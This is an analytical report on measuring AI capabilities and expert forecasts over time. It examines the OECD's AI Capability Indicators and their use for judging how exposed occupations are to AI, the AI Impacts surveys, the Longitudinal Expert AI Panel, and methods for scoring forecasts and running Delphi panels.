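A larger panel would give steadier ratings, so in June 2022 the OECD tested whether it could recruit one to rate science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. The project selected about 170 experienced experts and received 18 completed questionnaires from them, plus 15 from a group of 19 graduate students. Paying experts made the most difference, as more than half of those offered €800 completed the questionnaire, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report. However, the experts most often gave interest in the task as their reason for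 taking part. Many in industry were uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy.

Baret and colleagues concluded that repeating such a survey every two to five years with a large panel would be very difficult, if feasible at all. A small panel gave similar average results, but even the small panel took more time and money than the OECD had expected. Experts had also based many of their judgements on whichever benchmark results they knew. The OECD decided to collect those results directly and use experts mainly to interpret them.

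Early in the project, experts also raised a more basic doubt about using human tests. A person who answers a set of reading questions correctly can probably read other texts too, but this inference may fail for a machine, which can do well on one task without having an ability that carries over to others.

### Nine abilities and five levels

On 3 June 2025 the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators as a beta version, which it intended to revise after feedback. More than 50 experts had worked on them over five years. Each indicator is a scale on which level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago and level 5 describes AI that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the state of the art in November 2024:

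| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems for planning and checking designs |
| Creativity | 3 | Google's AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
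| Vision | 3 | Specialised computer vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

"Metacognition" means judging one's own knowledge and reasoning. "Symbolic" systems follow explicit rules and logic instead of learning patterns from large amounts of data.

The rating on each scale is the highest level at which AI shows robust and reliable performance, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. For the Vision scale, researchers sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. About half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The OECD rated Vision at level 3 because the few systems with level 4 abilities were not yet reliable enough.

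The OECD gives two versions of this rule. The methods chapter requires AI at a given level to reproduce *all* aspects of the ability up to that level, but the overview of the ratings requires only *most* of them. On the Language scale, experts placed language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, could not learn as they went along, and tended to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact. The OECD gave them a 3 because they met most of the other requirements. Under the stricter version, they would have received a 2.

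Ideally, each level would have a formal test that both people and AI systems could take. For many abilities no such test exists, so the OECD uses benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems where it can, and expert judgement to fill the gaps. Experts also judge how much a benchmark result shows. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but for the higher levels experts sometimes had to estimate without solid measurements.

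The mixture of evidence differs greatly between scales. For Language, the OECD reviewed one or more major benchmarks for each of about 20 types of task, half the number into which researchers typically divide the field. The Metacognition scale began with three benchmarks. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so the researchers considered what selected systems could produce. They rated Knowledge, learning and memory by inferring from the design of systems what those systems could store, retrieve and learn. For Vision, they supplemented the 120 applications with a literature review, a survey of computer scientists and, more questionably, ChatGPT's own answers about the state of the technology. A 3 for Vision is therefore based on much more measurement than a 3 for Creativity, although the two look the same in a table.

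### The Language scale, level by level

The Language scale combines six dimensions: command of meaning and style, the forms of communication a system can handle, the number of languages it can use, knowledge, reasoning and learning. Each level describes roughly how far a system has come on all six.

| Level | What a system at this level can do | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in one language, using rules that people wrote | Keyword search |
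| 2 | Produces grammatical language and solves basic problems, in the languages with the most data | Working out the grammar of a sentence |
| 3 | Reliably interprets and produces correct meanings in a variety of languages, with some logic and social reasoning | Scoring essays |
| 4 | Interprets context, draws on knowledge from the whole web, handles all forms of communication and includes some languages with little data | Dialogue |
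| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically, and keeps learning, including new languages from small datasets | Describing a video |

The OECD put Apple's assistant Siri at a low level 2 and the model behind ChatGPT at roughly level 3. The ChatGPT model's main strength was its broad knowledge. It was weak at reasoning and subtle uses of language. It was also weak at learning, because developers trained it in advance and it did not adapt afterwards.

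The typical tasks help readers imagine a level, but they aren't enough to determine a rating. Dialogue, for example, appears at level 4, and people were already holding long conversations with ChatGPT in 2024. The levels differ in how well a system handles the task, and the table gives no score to mark the boundary. Two competent panels could therefore read the same description and place a model one level apart.

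Combining six dimensions also means that a system can improve a great deal on one without moving up a level. A model that reasoned much better but still could not learn continuously might remain at level 3. Publishing a separate rating for each dimension would show such progress and make it easier to see why two panels disagreed.

### What the reviewers criticised

In late 2024 the OECD asked 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education to review the indicators. Some assessed whether the framework was comprehensive, and others examined the scale closest to their expertise. The OECD accepted that the indicators should cover more abilities, use benchmarks more consistently, account for AI systems working together, and deal with overlaps between scales. It also agreed to set up regular reviews and keep a repository of results.

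Some of the scales overlap but treat hallucination differently. AI learns to evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3 of the Metacognition scale, but hallucination remains a problem until level 5 of the Knowledge scale. The OECD attributes the difference to experts' differing views of how hard the problem is to solve, and says future versions may need to harmonise the scales. Until then, the same improvement in a model could raise one rating by a level and leave another unchanged.

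The most important criticism for policymakers is that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. On the Creativity scale, level 4 corresponds to the general population and level 5 to world-class creators, whereas level 5 on the Vision scale corresponds to human vision. "Human level" therefore refers to several different standards across the nine scales.

The OECD also acknowledges that every rating is a 2 or a 3 partly because of how it built the scales. Its experts put the steps that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD blog post about the indicators, describes AI as "still well behind humans across all scales". That conclusion is reasonable for 2024, but the ratings alone don't support it, because the same systems would have looked closer to human ability if the experts had treated the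 remaining distance as one level, and further from it if they had divided it into five.

### Old ratings and broad levels

The OECD fixed its ratings in November 2024 and published them seven months later. At the pace METR measured for models released since 2023, time horizons on METR's software tasks would have roughly tripled over those months. The delay mattered more than usual because reasoning models were arriving. The OECD's experts had considered an early one, the preview of OpenAI's o1, and judged it too brittle to change the Problem solving rating. The team left OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to the next edition.

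Broad levels make a rating less sensitive to this kind of delay and to noise. A new scaffold or a lucky run might add several points to a benchmark score but would hardly move a system from "some logic and social reasoning" to level 4. A minister can also remember nine ratings and explain what each one means, but could not do the same with a list of benchmark scores.

The drawback is that a rating can stay the same through years of rapid change. The Creativity rating of 3 is based on AlphaZero, which Google's researchers described in 2017, while the OECD considers language models typical level 2 systems. If the OECD had applied the same scale in late 2017, it could have given AI the same rating as in 2024, even though language models had since learned to write stories and produce computer programs. The Problem solving scale has a similar limitation. Its rating of 2 is based on symbolic systems,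 and the team put language models at 1, so language models could gain a whole level without changing the rating.

The OECD could show this movement without changing the five levels. For Vision, it could repeat its survey of applications and publish the share at each level. If the number at level 4 rose from 3 to 20 out of 120, governments would learn that reliable level 4 systems might be close, even while the rating remained at 3. For the other scales, it could publish a rating for each main type of AI system.

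Repeating the ratings will also create a linking problem. The OECD plans to revise the scales, and researchers sometimes make the benchmarks behind the Language levels harder as AI improves. If a new panel uses new descriptions to rate new systems, no one will know which of the three changes caused a higher rating. The simplest protection is to ask the new panel to rate GPT-4o again. GPT-4o would serve as an anchor, because any change in its rating would have to come from the scale or the experts.

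### Human ability as a yardstick

The OECD argues that human abilities are "relatively fixed over time", so a scale based on them should stay informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. Benchmarks without a human comparison can quickly become obsolete when a new model is released. On this reasoning, the OECD proposes that level 5 on every scale could define artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. It hopes this would let officials check companies' claims about AI for themselves.

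The argument deals with change over time, but people also differ from one another. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that many "human level" results come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or paid online workers. Such results depend on who was sampled as well as on the AI system. One co-author, José Hernández-Orallo, also co-wrote the OECD's Metacognition scale, so the criticism comes partly from the OECD's own experts.

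The paper proposes to define difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would succeed, and B is the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2.

The choice of people used for comparison can greatly change a system's level. In an invented example, 60% of university students can solve a problem but only 6% of the world's population can. With B at 10, the problem is at level 0.2 for the students and level 1.2 for the world. An AI system that solves it would be rated a full level higher if researchers compared it with the world's population instead of the students.

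The same level may also mean different things on different scales. If B is 10 for one ability and 3 for another, level 3 represents one person in 1,000 on the first scale and one in 27 on the second. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge to make the levels comparable. After this adjustment, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. The OECD has made no such adjustment, so a 3 for Language and a 2 for Social interaction don't show that AI is closer to people in Language.

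But no one has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the paper estimates the world's results from published results of tests such as PISA and TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science in schools. The researchers gave a language model each question, the share of the tested group that answered it correctly, and descriptions of that group and of the world's population, and asked it to predict the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. They checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of the whole sample. The best version made small errors and mostly ranked the questions correctly by difficulty. This is encouraging, but the check is limited because people who took the same test have more in common with each other than with the many adults who never took one.

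The method also covers only questions in text, so it can't yet help with robots or vision. Its baseline would shift slowly as the world's population ages and spends more years in school. The OECD could take a smaller step by stating for every level whether it means an average adult, a trained worker or a leading expert.

The OECD's scales measure how much of a human ability AI can reproduce. Even when that ability is well defined, the scales capture only part of what AI can do. Symbolic planning systems, for example, already outperform people in narrow fields such as logistics, but the OECD gives them a 2 because they can't handle problems in everyday language. A government that wants to know whether AI can do a specific dangerous task better than any person needs a test of that task.

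### The plan and what followed

When it released the beta version, the OECD planned to design an updating method during 2025 and publish the first update in early 2026. Expert groups would begin to study which missing abilities might be close to a breakthrough. A workshop in 2026 would identify levels without adequate tests, and work on new tests would start in 2027. The team's long-term aim is "a PISA for AI", a set of independent, purpose-built tests.

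The OECD also planned to launch a monthly expert survey in 2026, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, whose members say whether they agree with short statements about economics and how confident they are. The OECD's experts would judge statements about AI abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. This format avoids the worst burden of the earlier studies, since a few statements take far less time than 113 test questions. But the OECD had already found it hard to get busy experts to reply once, and a monthly panel needs the same people to reply twelve times a year.

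By mid-2026 the OECD had made the most progress in applying the existing ratings. It had also published a long technical report on its methods, with a draft scale for consciousness that the beta release had left out. In early 2026 the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to job tasks as the two priorities for the year. It did not mention the monthly survey. In April the OECD conference session *AI's Implications for work* (2026) introduced a database of occupations based on the indicators, and in May the OECD published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI.

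The update was late. In June 2026 the OECD's project website, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented the exposure measure but no new ratings and no expert panel. In July the OECD still described the indicators as a beta version, with a full version to follow. By then the ratings were 20 months old. Over roughly the first 15 of those months, METR's estimated time horizon for the best models rose from under an hour to about 12 hours.

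Some of the ratings are therefore probably out of date. Level 3 on the Problem solving scale includes science and mathematics problems stated in everyday words, like those in human exams. Romero and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the best models scored 85–88% on GPQA Diamond, where specialists average about 70%. Level 3 also requires social and ethical reasoning, so this result alone doesn't justify a higher rating, but the early 2026 update was supposed to weigh evidence of this kind.

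### From capability to occupations

The OECD's exposure measure, the AI Capability Gap index, compares AI's ratings on the nine scales with the levels that about 900 occupations require. A low value means that AI is close to having the abilities an occupation needs. The OECD intends the index to help governments think about the next five to ten years.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* illustrated the approach in 2025 with one part of a teacher's job, adapting lessons to students' needs. It tentatively rated this task as requiring level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI was rated 3, 2 and 2, a total of seven levels short. To cover every occupation, the OECD proposed surveying people who know a sample of jobs well, then using AI and statistical methods to extend their answers to the rest.

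Office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap, at 0.8, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*. Some, such as billing clerks and data entry keyers, are at or near zero. Production jobs follow at 2.0, although AI scores only 2 for manipulation. The OECD pointed out that robots can affect factory work without matching human hands, because factories can standardise objects and surroundings. The gap is 5.8 for both legal and teaching occupations and 6.4 for community and social services.

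Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, and that the effect on jobs also depends on costs, regulation and the choices of employers and society. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that a job will disappear. As with other AI scales, a gap of 4 isn't necessarily twice as large as a gap of 2. One missing ability may also do more to prevent automation than several small shortfalls that add up to the same number.

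The index is only as recent as its ratings. The OECD had published no newer ones when the index appeared in May 2026, so unless it used unpublished figures, it relied on AI capabilities from 18 months earlier. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. One overdue rating could therefore lead a labour ministry to spend its retraining budget on clerks and miss programmers and analysts. Until the OECD updates the scales, it would be safer to plan with two versions of the index, one with the published ratings and one with every cognitive rating a level higher.

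## Expert panels asked the same questions over time

While the OECD's experts judged what AI could already do, other projects ask experts what AI will do and by when, and repeat the questions to see whether opinion is shifting. The answers are beliefs and can be wrong, but they are useful to a government that has to plan ten years ahead, because tests can only measure AI that already exists.

The organisers of a repeated survey can invite a fresh sample each time or go back to the same people, who form a panel. Only a panel can show whether the average answer has moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered. For example, if half the respondents in one wave are economists who expect human-level AI in 2070 and half are engineers who expect it in 2040, the average is 2055. If engineers make up three quarters of the next wave, the average falls to about 2047,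 although nobody has changed their mind. The average would not change in a *matched panel*, which includes only the respondents who answered the same question in both waves.

A panel also makes small shifts easier to detect, because people usually differ from one another more than they change in a year. With equally large waves, the standard error of a change in the average is:

standard error = √(2σ²(1 − r) / n)

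Here σ is the spread of answers, n is the number of respondents in each wave, and r is the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers. With fresh samples, r is 0. If σ is 1 and n is 200, the standard error is 0.10 with fresh samples and 0.055 with a panel where r is 0.7. A shift of 0.20 would be two standard errors with fresh samples and more than three and a half with the panel.

Panels have weaknesses of their own. Members who drop out may hold different views from those who stay. Those who stay get practice at forecasting and may start to think differently from colleagues who never joined.

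### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running survey series that draws a new sample each time comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and late 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods states that the questions have stayed almost identical.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022, 738 people responded (17% of those contacted), and in 2023, 2,778 did (15%). The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher. Each survey asked about human-level AI in two ways, and the table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

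| Machines can do this better and more cheaply than people | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date for "every task" moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which may have changed many researchers' minds. But AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from authors at two conferences to authors at five conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences. Those respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample, so the wider invitations probably didn't cause the shift.

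This check can't show whether the people who chose to answer in 2023 resembled those who did in 2022. AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and sending a vague invitation that didn't mention risk. Even so, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level AI sooner than people who had studied in North America. If more of them had answered in one wave than in another, that alone would have moved the forecast date.

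Forecasts of distant dates are also unstable. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. If the average curve rises by only one percentage point a year around that point, a 13-point change in probability moves the date by 13 years. Forecasts of nearer milestones moved much less. Across 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the 50% date came forward by one year on average. Fitting and combining the curves also requires judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so anyone who continues the series should process every wave in the same way.

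### Tasks and occupations

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast dates for these two milestones were 104 years apart in the 2022 survey and 69 years apart in 2023. AI Impacts assigned the questions to respondents at random, so differences between the groups of researchers can't explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Respondents also reached the occupations question only after forecasting when four specific jobs, including surgeon, would be automated and naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult jobs may have led them to choose later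 dates.

The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the number of years until human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and their answers implied 34 years.

A minister could therefore hear that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 or by 2116, and both would be accurate reports of the same survey. Comparing waves partly avoids this problem, because any constant effect of the wording cancels out. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. This shift is better evidence that opinion changed than either date is of when human-level AI will arrive. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later, so even the direction of the trend depended on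 the wording.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first results.

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy. Each wave has five or six questions, and in the early waves the median expert spent 44 minutes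 on them.

When the answer is a number, panelists usually give three values. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who gives these figures sees a one-in-four chance that the share will be 9% or less, an even chance that it will be above 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. These are called quantile forecasts, and they show how sure each panelist is. The spread across the panel therefore has two parts:

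total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between forecasters' averages

Across all such questions, disagreement between experts and experts' own uncertainty each account for about half the total variance. For work hours in 2030, the total standard deviation is 22 percentage points, and 53% of the variance comes from experts' own uncertainty. If the experts all agreed but stayed as unsure as they are now, the standard deviation would fall only to about 16 points, and a government couldn't remove that remaining uncertainty by finding a better expert.

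Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. These explanations can show whether two panelists disagree about AI or understood the question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons because many panelists had misinterpreted it.

The panel doesn't fully represent the people invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of first-wave respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many are concerned about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups and less to the overrepresented ones, and their main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for instance if the company staff who agreed to join were less busy or less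 optimistic than their colleagues.

The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. Most of the experts who were going to drop out early seem to have done so after the first wave, which is a good sign for the later waves.

### The first repeated question

LEAP had a panel from the start, but it had no time series until it repeated a question in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question, which panelists had first answered in the summer of 2025, was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040.

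Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 a technology of the century (electricity), and level 9 a technology of the millennium (agriculture). Level 10, the highest, is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels. The expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. Someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

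| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters include only the 264 people who answered both times, so newcomers can't have caused the increases. The experts' change is equivalent to each of them moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

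Some individuals' forecasts changed much more than the averages did. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. Surveying a new sample each time could have shown the small rise in the average, but not these individual changes.

The 264 are about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. If the others left because they thought AI was overrated, the matched results would overstate the shift among experts as a whole. The institute could test for this by comparing the first forecasts of those who left and those who stayed.

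Panelists may also have influenced one another. The institute publishes results after each wave, so panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Superforecasters' forecasts started 0.36 levels below the experts' and ended 0.17 below, perhaps because the superforecasters had learned from events or had seen the experts' numbers. Asking a new group of superforecasters the same question would help tell these explanations apart.

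Two waves are too few to show whether opinion is shifting faster or more slowly than before. Murphy and colleagues planned to start returning to earlier questions in the second year. A third wave of the impact question would be more useful to a government following expert opinion than another new topic.

### A share reported as a probability

Readers misunderstood the question behind one of LEAP's most quoted results. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The institute then asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

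The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would call progress rapid. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two panelists could both answer 30% while expecting very different futures. One might be certain that progress will be moderate to fast and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. The other might see a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will.

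The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute penalises the square of the error, the second panelist does best by answering 30%, the average of the possible results. If it penalises the size of the error, the best answer is 0%, because that is the most likely result. Few people would work this out halfway through a survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

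Critics raised the problem on an online forum in November 2025. The institute defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a vote of the panel would give it a result to score forecasts against. It also thought the problem had little effect on its main findings. But it accepted that its description was wrong, and corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected text says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

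The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists could not choose less progress, so someone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" along with people who expected steady improvement.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used scenarios similar to LEAP's but asked respondents directly for their own probability of each. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, whereas LEAP's experts had expected about 72% of panelists to choose one of the two. The wording may explain some of the difference, but the two projects also questioned different people at different times. To measure the effect of the wording, the institute would have to randomly assign the two versions of the question within one panel.

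By its eighth wave, LEAP was asking a clearer question. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which the institute defined as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 80% and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050. The answer is a real probability, and the institute can settle the question by a vote, but it is still a forecast of what the panel will believe.

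The way a survey asks for a probability can change the answer. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risks from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events with their odds. Experts may be less susceptible, but an institution that repeats a question about a rare disaster should be especially reluctant to change the question's format.

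Shortened results can also mislead, and officials are more likely to read them than full reports. The fifth wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, argues that a blog summary of that wave differs greatly from the full report.

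### A baseline that doubled

For the question about work hours, the institute gave panelists a starting figure: generative AI had assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024. A later revision of the paper behind that estimate gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

The median forecast of 18% by 2030 therefore implied a little over a fourfold increase instead of a ninefold one, although no panelist had changed their forecast. Nobody knows what the panelists would have answered if they had seen the newer figure. Those who had based their forecast on ninefold growth would have answered 37%, while those who had pictured a typical office in 2030 might still have answered 18%.

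The revision also affects how accurate the forecasts look. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, most panelists expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, so they seem to have been too cautious about the level. But they had been shown a starting figure of 2%, which means they predicted a doubling in about a year. They may have overestimated growth, since the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is only 39%.

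If the institute asks this question again, it could show the old baseline to a random half of the panel and the new one to the other half. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure the effect of the baseline, and the institute could use it to link the two waves.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

AI has already passed, or nearly passed, several levels that the panel expected it to reach much later. The forecasts below come from Murphy and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute and Todd, who has been on the panel since August 2025.

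| Measure | Typical forecast by experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. According to a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the test had only 15 problems, and the new score came from solving five of them. The leading models had previously solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

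Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to slightly more than double by the end of 2026, but it doubled while the survey was still open. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that it had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

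Comparisons made this early exaggerate how cautious forecasters were. A forecast that a score will reach 75% by 2030 proves too low as soon as a model passes 75%, which could happen in 2026, but it cannot prove too high until 2030 is over. The first errors found will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if the panel overestimates just as often. Questions whose deadlines have passed give a fairer test, but LEAP has few of them so far.

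In an older tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts about many risks and milestones. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute published in September 2025, checks the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would achieve a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

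A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, which is why LEAP uses scoring rules of this kind for its accuracy prizes.

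### What one outcome can show

In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved at the time. Todd notes that AI solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

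This doesn't show that 60% was wrong, since events given a 60% chance should happen about six times in ten. But it does favour higher forecasts over lower ones. A quarter of the experts had given more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. The event was 2.7 times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%, so a minister who had trusted two such experts equally should now put more trust in the one who said 81%.

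The timing of the solution is more surprising than the solution itself. A 60% chance over the 15 years from 2026 to 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel on several questions, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. AI researchers outside the panel were further off. Their median estimate in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind in about 2054.

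Scoring many forecasts together can show whether a panel's probabilities are reliable. If 100 independent events each have a 60% chance, about 60 should happen, and the number will usually fall between 50 and 70. If 80 happened, the forecasts were too low. Quantile forecasts allow a similar check, since about half of outcomes should fall between a panelist's lower and upper values.

However, forecasts about AI are not independent. If a new training method speeds up progress, scores in mathematics, programming and science may all beat expectations, so 100 questions might provide only as much evidence as ten. The panel therefore also needs questions about investment, adoption and employment, and results from years of both slow and fast progress.

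A long record of forecast scores would also help with questions that no one can settle soon. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether the panelists whose short-term forecasts are most accurate hold different views about the long term. If they do, a government could give those views more weight, though skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting what society will be like in 2040.

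The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect forecasts from AI models too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the chance of various catastrophes, almost in real time. LEAP's human experts had estimated a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century. Models can answer the same question every day, but replacing an old model with a new one changes the panel. To keep the series comparable, the institute would need to run both models for a while, as a statistics office does when it changes a questionnaire.

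### Delphi and independent forecasts

LEAP collects individual forecasts and combines them by calculation. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and the OECD tried in 2021, experts see the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own, usually until the answers stop changing much. The European Commission used a Delphi survey in BOHEMIA, a foresight study of 2017 and 2018 that helped it prepare Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Delphi suits this work because officials choosing research priorities need to know which developments experts consider plausible, why, and how likely they are.

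The exchange between rounds can correct mistakes. An expert who knows about a new result can tell the others, and the comments may reveal that a question is ambiguous. A round of discussion might have exposed the confusion over LEAP's three scenarios before the institute published the answers.

The cost is a loss of independence. Averaging works well when experts make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is:

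error = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If 100 experts are each typically wrong by 20 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is wrong by about 2 points. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.25, the average is wrong by about 10 points, and adding thousands more experts would barely help. Experts who move towards the group's answer out of deference raise r and narrow the range of answers, so the group looks more certain without knowing any more.

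Panelists who answer separately can still make the same error, which averaging can't remove. LEAP's panelists worked alone, but they all saw the same 2% baseline for AI-assisted work hours, and many of them follow the same news and benchmark results.

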